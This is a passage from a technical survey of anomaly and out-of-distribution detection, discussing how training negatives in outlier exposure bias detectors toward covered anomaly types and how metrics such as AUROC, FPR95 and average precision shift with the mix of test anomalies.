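where s_N is a distance from the stored normal features and s_A a distance from the stored defects. The formula itself favours covered anomalies. Of two points with s_N = 1, one at distance 0.1 from a stored defect scores 0.97, and one at distance 1 scores 0.70. The method can still find new defects because s_N does most of the work, but a defect unlike any in storage starts at a disadvantage.

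Other recent benchmarks do not fully compare performance on seen and unseen defects. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) draws its training defects at random from all types, so every type in the test also appears in training. It omits the open-set version because the detectors already performed poorly in this easier one. *ISP-AD* (2025), a dataset of synthetic and real defects, proposes adding new kinds of defect to the training set as they appear. This is sensible in a factory, but it helps only after someone has found the first examples by other means.

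*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 algorithms in more than 700,000 experiments on tables, images, text and video. Methods designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies led only when labels were extremely scarce. General classifiers and pretrained models for tabular data overtook them as labels increased. DevNet had the best average precision on tabular data, 55.5%, when 1% of anomalies were labelled, but with all of them labelled it reached 72.2%, against 88.3% for the general classifier CatBoost. The general classifiers and pretrained models also did better when the test data shifted away from the training distribution, so designing a method for scarce labels does not ensure that it will detect new kinds of anomalies.

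### Changing the negatives in outlier exposure

The detectors discussed so far have no inlier classes to tell apart. Outlier exposure starts from a classifier, which can still use its ordinary confidence where there are no negatives, so we might expect less damage. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As negatives, they used either house numbers from SVHN, photographs from CIFAR-10, or generated images that resemble CIFAR-100 photographs but belong to none of its classes. The independent test set was Tiny-ImageNet, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs that was not used for negatives in any run.

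For the larger of their two networks, AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet was 81.8% without negatives, 82.8% with house numbers, 83.0% with CIFAR-10 and 85.6% with the generated images. The order was the same for the smaller network. House numbers also improved detection of CIFAR-10 photographs, from 80.5% to 83.0%, though the two have little in common. None of these tests showed the losses seen with Deep SAD. This agrees with the earlier finding that outlier exposure with house numbers did no worse than an ordinary classifier on other test sets.

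The generated images helped most even though they were made to look like the inliers, whereas shirts, the negatives most similar to tops, did the most damage. One likely reason is that the generated images resemble photographs from 100 classes and differ from them in many ways, while shirts differ from tops in only a few consistent ways. The classifier also has to keep features that separate its 100 classes, and some of those features help it spot anomalies. Mukhoti and colleagues did not test each detector on the kind of negative it had trained on, so their results show that the benefit extends to other kinds of anomalies but not how much larger it is for the kind used in training.

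Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022) made that comparison for one kind of anomaly in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*. Their inliers are clean CIFAR images, and their anomalies are CIFAR images with a corruption such as added noise, at severity 2 or 5. They trained outlier exposure on either the Tiny Images collection or images with the test corruption at the other severity. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over corruption types, with the worst type in brackets.

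| Inliers and test severity | Tiny Images as negatives | Same corruption, other severity |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severity 2 | 70 (52) | 89 (65) |
| CIFAR-10, severity 5 | 86 (63) | 98 (78) |
| CIFAR-100, severity 2 | 65 (52) | 85 (59) |
| CIFAR-100, severity 5 | 76 (62) | 97 (67) |

Matching the type of corruption added 12 to 21 points on average. But at severity 2, the worst corruption type reached only 65% and 59%, so even an anomaly of a type included in training can be hard to detect if it barely differs from an inlier. Țifrea and colleagues did not train on one corruption and test on another, which would have shown whether training on noise, for example, makes a detector worse at detecting blur.

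The severity experiment is also the only one of these image experiments to include a large and varied set of negatives. Deep SAD used 600 negative images from a single class and a small network with no prior training. Learning to reject shirts may have overwritten much of what the network had used to recognise boots. A larger network trained on thousands of kinds of object might keep both abilities, or it might have gaps like the one for trousers, spread so thinly among its negatives that a test on a few datasets would miss them. The experiments with one or two negative classes cannot distinguish these possibilities. Training on Tiny Images did leave a gap for corrupted photographs, but a blurred picture of a familiar object is an unusual anomaly, and a collection chosen for its variety of objects may contain few examples of blur.

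## Whether broad negative datasets remove the bias

The main reply to this criticism is that negatives only have to vary enough that the detector must learn what inliers look like, even if they don't include every kind of anomaly. If the inliers are photographs of trucks and every negative shows a dog, a detector can succeed by looking for fur, and it may then accept a photograph of a bridge. If the negatives show dogs, bridges, kitchens, tools and printed pages, they have little in common except that none is a truck. The detector then does best by learning to recognise trucks, so it should also reject things unlike any of its negatives. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this rationale for outlier exposure, which they describe as teaching "a more conservative concept of the inliers".

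In the one-dimensional example, uniform negatives removed the bias within their range. Photographs fill the space of possible images far less evenly, so the claim that broad negative datasets also remove it needs evidence from real detectors.

### Outlier exposure on unseen test sets

Hendrycks and colleagues tested five image classifiers, each on eight or nine sets of anomalies. For the two classifiers that used larger images, they took negatives from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. They first removed every image in ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class subset that supplied some of the test anomalies. They set the loss weight using separate anomalies, such as scrambled or colour-inverted inliers, so they did not train or tune on the test sets. The table gives the average false-alarm rate (FPR95) in per cent.

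| Inliers | Source of negatives | Without negatives | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 scenes | ImageNet-22K | 63.5 | 28.2 |

All five averages improved, but the gains varied widely between test sets. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier, false alarms fell from 63.6% to 0.4% when the anomalies were photographs of scenes. On two kinds of random noise, they fell only from 72.6% to 45.4% and from 51.7% to 49.0%. On computer-generated blobs, which are also unlike photographs, they fell from 79.4% to zero, so specialisation in photographs does not seem to explain the difference. The choice of anomaly score partly explains the poor results on noise. The network had learned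 to treat noise differently, but the usual score uses only the largest probability and largely failed to reflect this. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead measured how far the whole prediction was from uniform, AUROC on the first kind of noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

Anomalies close to the inliers were harder to detect. With CIFAR-100 as inliers and CIFAR-10 as anomalies, outlier exposure raised AUROC only from 75.4% to 75.7%. With 365 kinds of scene as inliers and 69 other kinds as anomalies, AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1%, and the false alarm rate stayed at about 87%. The Tiny ImageNet classifier improved far more on unfamiliar ImageNet classes, from 72.8% to 97.9%. Its negatives came from the wider ImageNet collection, which may have helped. But a shared source isn't always enough, because the CIFAR images and their negatives both came from 80 Million Tiny Images.

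### Variety and quantity

Hendrycks and colleagues also varied the negatives for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Average precision was 59.2% without negatives, 78.5% with ten classes of CIFAR-100 as negatives, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Further classes barely helped, but the much more varied Tiny Images collection gave 90.5%. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 from that collection worked almost as well as the roughly 1% of its 80 million images that the researchers often used.

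When the negative examples have very little variety, the result depends heavily on which classes the developer picks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a classifier for keyboards and porcupines with an extra class trained on cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Broader negatives should prevent this kind of failure, so the example isn't evidence against them.

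The kind of variety also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to negatives that were difficult for the network, which improved its detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened its detection of noise. When the negatives were inliers with added noise, the network learned to recognise the noise but got no better at detecting other anomalies.

### Evidence from text

The same paper tested broad negatives on text, using sentences from Wikipedia articles. The inliers were newsgroup posts, short questions or film reviews, and the paper tested each classifier on ten test sets, including emails, restaurant reviews and image captions. With the threshold set to catch 90% of anomalies, the average false alarm rate fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8% for questions, and from 74.9% to 27.3% for film reviews. The rate fell in all 30 combinations of inlier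 dataset and test set.

In the one comparison reported, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg as the source of negatives raised the average AUROC for film reviews only from 89.3% to 90.1%. Processing the negatives to look more like the inliers mattered more. It improved detection significantly because the network could otherwise tell the two apart by superficial cues.

Results for language models were mixed. These models predict the next word or character, and the anomaly score measures how poorly they predict a passage. With newspaper text as inliers, training with negatives reduced the word model's average false alarm rate from 48.5% to 1.0%, but the character model's only from 99.0% to 89.4%. On weblogs, the character model still flagged every inlier at the 90% setting, although its AUROC rose from 68.9% to 79.2%.

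These results suggest that the benefit of broad negatives carries over from one genre of English to another. But all the test sets are in English, so they don't show whether Wikipedia sentences would help a detector recognise computer code or another language.

### When a few images are enough

If varied negatives mainly teach a detector about the inliers, a small sample of them might be enough. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* on 30 ImageNet classes, using each class in turn as the inliers and the other 29 as anomalies. They trained an ordinary binary classifier to separate the inliers from random ImageNet-22K images, again with ImageNet-1K removed. The best earlier method, which used no negatives, had an average AUROC of 91.6%. The classifier reached 97.7% with all the negatives and needed only about 256 of them to beat the earlier method.

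The researchers also trained detectors on a single negative, using a search to find the most and least useful images. Across ten ImageNet classes, the hypersphere classifier, which maps inliers close to a central point, had an average AUROC of 79.3% with the best image and 39.2% with the worst. The ordinary classifier averaged 75.5% and 26.3%. The search used test performance to pick the images, so a developer could not repeat it for unknown anomalies, but it shows that a poorly chosen negative can make a detector much worse than guessing. With randomly chosen negatives, the hypersphere classifier also outperformed the ordinary classifier until there were about 32 negatives on ImageNet, or eight on CIFAR-10.

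Liznerski and colleagues identify several conditions under which a few negatives are not enough:

- **Varied inliers.** When all classes but one were inliers, the detectors needed more negatives to perform well.
- **Images other than ordinary photographs of objects.** With 47 kinds of texture, such as "cracked" and "braided", AUROC was only about 73% even with the full set of negatives.
- **Subtle defects.** On MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured goods, the ordinary classifier reached 66% and the hypersphere classifier about 70%, compared with about 99% for the best method designed for such defects. Adding more random photographs made little difference.

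The success with 256 images came in a favourable case, because both the negatives and the test anomalies were photographs of everyday things and the inliers belonged to a single class. The result shows that a detector can learn from a small sample of a broad collection, but the experiment did not test anomalies of a kind that the collection lacks.

A detector can also be exposed to varied images through pretraining. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, compares an image with written descriptions. Given only the name of the inlier class and the phrase "a photo of something", it had an AUROC of 99.88% on the 30 ImageNet classes, but only 59.0% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. To do well on MNIST, it needed examples from the right domain. Fine-tuning it on the inlier digit, with mostly handwritten letters as negatives, raised its AUROC there to 96.0%.

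### The dispute over narrow negative sets

Shafaei and colleagues used a three-dataset test, which keeps training negatives separate from test anomalies, and reported that detectors trained on negatives performed below average. In *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) replied that the average included results from narrow negative sets such as MNIST. They recommended a very diverse set such as ImageNet instead.

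The objection is reasonable, since a detector can learn to separate photographs from handwritten digits without learning much about photographs, and the CIFAR-100 experiment above shows that variety matters. But an average over many negative sets still helps a developer who doesn't know which set will work best for future anomalies. The MNIST argument explains why the average was low, but it doesn't show that ImageNet is broad enough.

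Bevandić and colleagues trained a network on Vistas, a varied collection of street images, with ImageNet images as negatives, and tested it on WildDash, a set of difficult driving scenes. The negatives raised average precision from 6.0% to 46.8% when the anomalies were animals pasted into the scenes, and from 55.7% to 99.3% when they were whole images from elsewhere. The network also flagged text, digital noise and a toy-brick construction, none of which is an ImageNet class. These examples suggest that it can detect anomalies outside the ImageNet classes, but they are individual pictures and don't measure how often it does so. In another picture, the network failed to detect birds on the road accurately, although ImageNet contains many birds. Bevandić and colleagues called for larger test sets with more content from outside ImageNet.

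One of their experiments shows that broad negatives cannot make up for narrow inliers. When they replaced Vistas with Cityscapes, which has less variety in weather, cameras and locations, average precision fell from 46.8% to 13.9% on pasted animals and from 99.3% to 66.6% on whole images. The negatives were the same, but the network had learned to recognise only the streets in Cityscapes, so it mistook many ordinary WildDash pixels for anomalies.

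In their later paper on noisy negatives, Bevandić and colleagues explicitly assumed that the inliers come from a narrow field, such as driving, and the negatives from a much more diverse dataset. They also noted that earlier methods of training on negatives are sensitive to the choice of dataset.

### When the inliers are already broad

A classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet does not meet these assumptions, because few collections are much more varied than its inliers. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared this situation with the usual small benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure with 300,000 random images as negatives raised average AUROC over six test sets from 94.4% to 98.6%.

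They then trained larger networks on ImageNet and on collections of birds, cars and aircraft. The negatives were either scenes from Places or images from YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million general photographs. The table gives AUROC as a percentage. Where there are two figures, the second is for the harder classes, which are more similar to the inliers.

| Test anomalies | No negatives | Places | YFCC15M |
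|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted ImageNet photographs | 67.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Artistic versions of ImageNet classes | 86.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Unfamiliar ImageNet classes | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Unfamiliar birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
| Unfamiliar cars | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| Unfamiliar aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |
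| Average of the ten figures | 82.7 | 79.1 | 74.0 |

(The averages in the last row come from the figures above them. The paper prints slightly lower ones for the two runs with negatives.)

Outlier exposure helped only with unfamiliar ImageNet classes, and only when the negatives were scenes. The more general collection of negatives did worse than scenes on every test of unfamiliar classes, which is evidence against the idea that more varied negatives are always better.

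Wang and colleagues attribute the results to the distance between the negatives and the test anomalies. They represented each image by its features in a trained network, found the K nearest negatives for every anomaly, and averaged the distances. AUROC fell as this average rose, on both the small and the large benchmarks. The training images most similar to an anomaly were usually negatives on the small benchmarks, but not consistently on the large ones. They conclude that much of outlier exposure's strong performance on standard benchmarks comes from overlap between the negatives and the test anomalies.

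That conclusion supports the case against taking benchmark scores at face value, but the evidence is a correlation across a few negative sets, which differ in more than their distance from the test anomalies. For example, a general photo collection is likely to contain many objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Training a classifier to be uncertain about those objects works against its main task, however far the negatives are from the test anomalies. Bevandić and colleagues had the same problem with cars and buildings in ImageNet, but these inliers were a small share of their negatives.

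### A newer method and a shared source

The large-scale failure might lie in outlier exposure itself, and another way of using the same negatives might work better. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose such a method, RecOE. It learns two sets of directions in the network's feature space, one that describes inliers well and one that describes negatives well. For each set j, the method measures how much of an image's feature vector the directions fail to capture:

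$$E_j(x)=\big\|\hat z_j-U_jU_j^{T}\hat z_j\big\|^2$$

Here ẑ_j is the feature vector, scaled to length one and centred on the average for set j, and the columns of U_j are the directions. The anomaly score, E_in − E_aux, is higher the worse the inlier directions describe an image compared with the negative directions. An inlier with errors of 0.1 and 0.8 scores −0.7. An anomaly that resembles the negatives might have errors of 0.8 and 0.1 and score 0.7, while one that fits neither set, with errors of 0.8 and 0.8, scores 0. The score therefore still favours anomalies that resemble the negatives, although others can rank well above the inliers.

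Shen and colleagues report FPR95 with the roles of inliers and anomalies reversed, as the share of anomalies that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of inliers. The table shows this share as a percentage, averaged over several test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability, no negatives | 52.2 | 75.2 |
| Best detector without negatives | 19.6 | 48.6 |
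| Outlier exposure | 13.8 | 61.9 |
| RecOE | 4.4 | 36.3 |

Outlier exposure again beat the best detector without negatives on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, even though its ImageNet negatives came from the much larger ImageNet-21K collection. RecOE did better with the same negatives, so the loss function explains part of outlier exposure's failure on ImageNet. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the detectors without negatives used the network before it was fine-tuned.

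RecOE's results also give some support to the idea that negatives are useful mainly because they help a detector learn about inliers. On ImageNet, a version with only the inlier directions accepted 38.2% of anomalies, close to the full method's 36.3%, while a version with only the negative directions accepted 76.6%. But the full method beat Mahalanobis++, a detector that uses no negatives, only on anomalies close to the inliers. On more distant ones, it accepted 31.5%, compared with 27.9% for Mahalanobis++.

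Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 100 ImageNet-1K classes as inliers and 800 others as negatives. Drawing both from the same dataset rules out shortcuts such as differences in resizing. The test anomalies still came from other datasets of plants and animals, scenes, and textures. Outlier exposure accepted 69.2% of them and had an AUROC of 85.8%, while RecOE accepted 63.6% and had an AUROC of 80.8%.

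The researchers take this as a sign that RecOE does not depend solely on a diverse negative set. However, its AUROC was 9.5 points above that of outlier exposure in the main ImageNet experiment and 5 points below it here. The number of inlier classes changed along with the negatives, so the cause of this reversal is unclear. The experiment also has no detector trained without negatives, so it is impossible to tell how much either method gained from them.

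### The cost to classification

Broad negatives can also make a classifier worse at its original task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, which found no benefit from outlier exposure on MNIST, compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with small ImageNet photographs as negatives and one without. The classifier trained with negatives was more than 10 percentage points less accurate on pictures of familiar classes with a changed style or quality, and it was also less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The paper argues that training a network to be uncertain about many varied inputs makes it worse at handling unusual examples of the classes it knows.

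Training with negatives does not always reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate rose only from 5.2% to 5.3% when they fine-tuned it with negatives, and fell to 4.3% when they used negatives from the start of training. But those figures do not cover altered images, where the larger loss appeared.

Wang and colleagues measured detection and classification together on their large benchmark. An accepted image counted as correct if the classifier labelled it correctly, and a rejected image counted as correct if it was an anomaly that the classifier would have mislabelled. Averaged over thresholds, the score was 0.658 without negatives and 0.611 with negatives from YFCC15M.

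### What theory can guarantee

Some methods try to allow for the gap between negatives and real anomalies. Wang and colleagues describe one from 2023, called DAL, which trains against the worst anomalies within a certain distance of the negatives. The distance is the Wasserstein distance W, the least average distance by which one would have to move the examples in one distribution to turn it into another. A standard inequality shows why it matters. Let Q be the distribution of the negatives, P that of the real anomalies, and ℓ(x) the detector's loss when x is an anomaly. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance, then

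$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(x)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x)] + L\,W(P,Q)$$

The loss on real anomalies is at most the loss on the negatives plus an allowance for how far the anomalies are from the negatives. If the real anomalies lie within the chosen distance, a detector that does well in the worst case will also do well on them. But a developer can't check whether the real anomalies lie within that distance without knowing what they are.

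The earlier example with inliers at 0, negatives at 4 and anomalies at −4 shows how little the inequality may guarantee. The Wasserstein distance between the negatives and the anomalies is 8, and L is 4. The average loss on the negatives is about 0.06, so the inequality allows a loss of up to about 32 on the anomalies. The actual loss is about 24. Training against everything within a distance of 8 would not help. The inliers are only 4 away from the negatives, so that range includes "anomalies" identical to the inliers, which no detector could separate.

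Wasserstein distance also measures breadth poorly. The uniform negatives on the interval from −10 to 10 include inputs around −4, but their distance from the anomalies there is still more than 5. A simpler inequality describes coverage better. If no input is more than C times as common among the real anomalies as among the negatives, and the loss is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(x)] \;\le\; C\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x)]$$

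Suppose the negatives contain 1,000 equally common kinds of object and the system meets only one of them in use. Then C is 1,000. A detector that misses 0.1% of the negatives on average could miss every example of that one kind, because that kind makes up only 0.1% of the negatives. For a kind with no examples among the negatives, no finite C exists, so the inequality gives no bound.

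## How the mix of test anomalies determines the score

A detector can miss every example of a rare kind of anomaly in the test set and lose almost no recall. Its overall score therefore depends on how common each kind of anomaly is, as well as on how well it detects each kind.

### Scores that are weighted averages

Suppose a share π_k of the test anomalies belongs to type k, and the shares add up to one. Drawing a random test anomaly then means picking type k with probability π_k and drawing an anomaly a_k of that type. AUROC is the probability that this anomaly has a higher score s than a random inlier x, with ties counting as half, so

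$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\sum_k \pi_k\,P\big(s(a_k)>s(x)\big)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathrm{AUROC}_k$$

For recall at a fixed false-positive rate, the evaluator sets the threshold τ from the inliers alone, so a change in the mix of anomalies does not move it. If F_k(τ) is the share of type k that scores at most τ, then

$$\mathrm{Recall}=\sum_k \pi_k\,\big(1-F_k(\tau)\big)$$

Detector A, trained on real negatives, might have an AUROC of 98% on covered anomalies and 75% on uncovered ones, while detector B, trained without negatives, has 88% on both. If 90% of the test anomalies are covered, A scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 75 = 95.7% and beats B. If only 20% are covered, the same detector scores 79.6% and loses to B. If p is the covered share, the two detectors tie when 75 + 23p = 88, which gives p ≈ 57%.

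Real detectors can behave this way too. In the clothing experiment of Ye and colleagues, Deep SAD, trained with shirts as negatives, had an average recall of 84% on shirts, pullovers and coats and 22% on footwear. Deep SVDD, trained without negatives, had 12% on the same clothes and 59% on footwear. On a test that mixed the two groups, Deep SAD would have the higher recall if shirts, pullovers and coats made up more than about a third of the anomalies.

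The weighted average holds only if every type of anomaly is compared with the same inliers. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives the general formula for data in which each group has its own positives and negatives. It averages the AUROCs for every combination of a positive group and a negative group, weighted by the number of pairs. With one shared pool of inliers, it reduces to the formula above. Otherwise, comparisons between groups also affect the overall score. In the paper's six-item example, the AUROC is 100% within one group and 50% within the other, but 89% overall.

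When all anomaly types share the same inliers, a detector with the higher AUROC on every type also has the higher AUROC on every mix. This can fail when the inliers differ. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an extreme example with three groups. One score ranks every positive above every negative within each group, but it also ranks everything in the third group above everything in the second, and everything in the second above everything in the first. Its AUROC is 100% within each group but 66.7% on an equal mix of all three. A second score, with an AUROC of 70.8% on every group and every mix, is therefore better on that equal mix, even though it is worse on each group alone and on every mix of two.

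Such reversals also occur in real data. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 595 pairs of uncertainty scores for a language model's answers and found 66 in which one score won within each of the four tasks but lost on some mixture of them. A road-scene benchmark that adds wet or gravel roads changes the inliers as well as the anomalies. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark for dense detection, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) note that a detector may mistake such surfaces themselves for anomalies.

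### Why FPR95 can hide a whole type

For FPR95, the evaluator sets the threshold from the anomalies instead of the inliers, so a change in the mix of anomalies moves it.

Suppose a test has 960 covered and 40 uncovered anomalies, and every covered one outscores every uncovered one. The threshold has to catch 95% of the anomalies, or 950, so it can miss the ten lowest-scoring covered anomalies and all 40 uncovered ones. Lowering the scores of those 40 further would not change FPR95. With 900 covered and 100 uncovered anomalies, however, the threshold has to catch 50 of the uncovered ones, so their median score determines FPR95.

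The table shows how abrupt this change can be. Inlier scores follow N(0,1) and scores for covered anomalies follow N(4,1). Scores for uncovered anomalies also follow N(0,1), so the detector cannot tell them from inliers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Uncovered share of anomalies | AUROC | Recall at 5% false alarms | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 4.0 |
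| 10 | 94.8 | 89.7 | 50 |
| 20 | 89.8 | 80.3 | 75 |

When uncovered anomalies make up 4% of the test anomalies, FPR95 still looks good, although the detector misses 96% of the uncovered ones at the FPR95 threshold. At a 10% share, FPR95 looks very poor. AUROC and recall fall steadily over the same range.

Many papers average FPR95 over separate test sets, which gives a different result from pooling them. In this example, FPR95 is 0.9% on covered anomalies alone and 95% on uncovered ones, so the average is 48%. A test that pools equal numbers of both gives 90%. The average uses a different threshold for each test set, whereas a deployed detector must use one threshold for all inputs.

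The reversed FPR95 that Shen and colleagues report is one minus recall at a 5% false-positive rate. This makes it a weighted average over anomaly types, so it does not have this problem. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) also use this reversed definition. Chan and colleagues treat anomalies as the positive class, so FPR95 on their road benchmark can hide a rare type.

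### Average precision and the frequency of anomalies

Average precision depends on the mix of anomalies and also on how common anomalies are overall. Let ρ be the share of anomalies in the test data, and let R(t) and F(t) be the recall and false-positive rate at threshold t. Then

$$\mathrm{precision}(t)=\frac{\rho R(t)}{\rho R(t)+(1-\rho)F(t)}$$

A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 81% if anomalies make up 5% of the data, but 29% if they make up 0.5%. This drop comes entirely from the smaller share of anomalies, not from which anomalies the test contains. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, points out that a detector that scores inputs at random has an average precision equal to ρ, the share of anomalies in the data. It also gives a simulated example with rare positives in which AUROC is 95% and average precision is 32%.

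*Anomaly Detection* (Fourure, Javaid and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily an evaluator can exploit this. The paper tests a standard one-class detector on network-traffic data in which 19.7% of the samples counted as anomalies. With an ordinary split that held out 20% of the data for testing, average precision was 30%. Moving the unused anomalies from the training portion into the test set raised it to 65%, and then cutting the normal test samples to 5% of those available raised it to 87%. AUROC stayed between 73% and 74% throughout. These changes raised the share of anomalies in the test set from about 20% to 55% and then 83%, so most of the increase in average precision would have occurred even with random scoring.

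Dividing a test set by anomaly type also changes ρ. Suppose a detector has 80% recall and 1% false positives on a test with 5% anomalies. Splitting the anomalies into two equally easy halves and testing each against all the inliers lowers precision from 81% to 68% for both halves. A table of average precision by type can therefore make every type look harder than the full test set.

Even at a fixed ρ, average precision is not a simple weighted average over types. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the area under the precision-recall curve, essentially the same measure, in a form that amounts to averaging the precision at each anomaly's score:

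$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{precision}(s(a_k))\big]$$

The shares are weights, but they also affect the precision inside the brackets, because R(t) includes anomalies of every type. Covered anomalies ranked near the top raise the precision at the scores of uncovered anomalies ranked lower.

McDermott and colleagues also prove that average precision rises more when a ranking mistake is corrected among high-scoring items than among low-scoring ones. Consider five items ranked from highest score to lowest: inlier, anomaly, anomaly, inlier, anomaly. Swapping the first two raises average precision from 59% to 76%, while swapping the last two raises it only to 64%. Either swap raises AUROC from 33% to 50%. If covered anomalies tend to have higher scores, a developer who selects models by average precision may therefore favour improvements on covered anomalies over equal improvements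 on uncovered ones.

### Pixels as test items

In dense detection, each pixel is a separate test item, so π_k is usually a type's share of the anomalous pixels. An object's weight therefore depends on its area in the image. In Chan and colleagues' RoadAnomaly21 dataset, the anomalous regions range from 122 to 883,319 pixels, so the largest has about 7,240 times the weight of the smallest.

Distance has the same effect, because the area an object covers in an image falls with the square of its distance. A box 10 metres away covers about 25 times as many pixels as the same box at 50 metres. Grcić and colleagues examined LostAndFound, a set of street scenes with small obstacles, at distances between 5 and 50 metres. More than 60% of the anomalous pixels were closer than 15 metres, so AP and FPR95 mostly reflect nearby obstacles. Their comparison of detectors at different distances includes these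 FPR95 figures, in per cent:

| Distance | Separate outlier output, real negatives | ODIN, no negatives | Synthetic negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 7.9 | 10.9 | 0.7 |
| 10–15 m | 10.6 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| 20–25 m | 23.6 | 13.4 | 1.1 |
| 45–50 m | 52.0 | 37.9 | 8.8 |

The detector trained on real negatives beats ODIN, which adjusts an ordinary classifier's confidence scores, only at the shortest distance. The experiment does not separate distance from coverage, so it is not evidence that the negatives caused the detector's weakness at longer distances. But it shows that the ranking of detectors can depend on distance, and a score pooled over pixels hides this.

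AP also depends on the overall share of pixels that are anomalous. Anomalies make up about 14% of the scored pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% in RoadObstacle21, the other dataset from Chan and colleagues. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have 93% precision on the first and 20% on the second. The best detector in their comparison, which uses negatives, had almost the same AP on both (85.5% and 85.1%), but its FPR95 was 15.0% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.8% on RoadObstacle21.

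The score also depends on which part of the image is evaluated. LostAndFound evaluations usually count only pixels in the road area, but *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) counts the whole frame because a deployed system has to process all of it. Based on the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues report, counting the whole frame would lower the share of anomalous pixels from about 0.8% to 0.1%. At 80% recall and a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, precision would fall from 39% to 9%. The false-positive rate would probably change too, because the inliers would include buildings, sky and vegetation.

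Chan and colleagues also score each connected anomalous region separately, so that large objects do not dominate the score. They found that detectors often missed small obstacles completely. However, their default procedure for the obstacle dataset discards predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, even though the smallest obstacle has 18 pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that this may understate how well some methods detect small debris.

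*OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that scores individual objects. It includes objects as small as 10 pixels, because a vehicle needs to detect distant hazards early enough to react. Scoring by object removes the bias towards large objects, but someone still has to decide how much each dataset or type of anomaly should count. The headline OoDIS score weights three datasets by their number of images. The best method in the paper's comparison scores 27.1%, 11.4% and 27.2% on the three, and 25.2% overall. With equal weights, its overall score would be 21.9%.

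### When a score is inflated

A score of 95.7% for detector A is correct for a test in which 90% of the anomalies are covered. It becomes misleading when someone uses it to predict performance on a different mix. If π′_k are the shares in the intended use, the amount by which the benchmark overstates AUROC is

$$\sum_k(\pi_k-\pi'_k)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_k$$

The benchmark overstates A's AUROC by 16.1 percentage points if 20% of the anomalies in use are covered, but understates it by about one point if 95% are covered. Anyone claiming that a score is inflated therefore needs to state the target mix. Movahhedrad and colleagues likewise require evaluators to justify the range of mixtures they consider on external grounds, because picking a convenient range after seeing the results changes the claim.

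An evaluator who doesn't know the target mix can still calculate how far the mix would have to move to change a decision. Starting from 90% covered anomalies, the covered share has to fall by 33 percentage points before B matches A, and by 38 before B's AUROC is one point higher. A developer who is confident that the covered share in use will stay above 57% can prefer A without knowing the exact mix.

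Whether an anomaly is covered also depends on the detector's negatives. A detector trained with animals as negatives and one trained with furniture cover different shares of the anomalies in the same test set, so comparing them requires grouping anomalies by content, such as animals and boxes.

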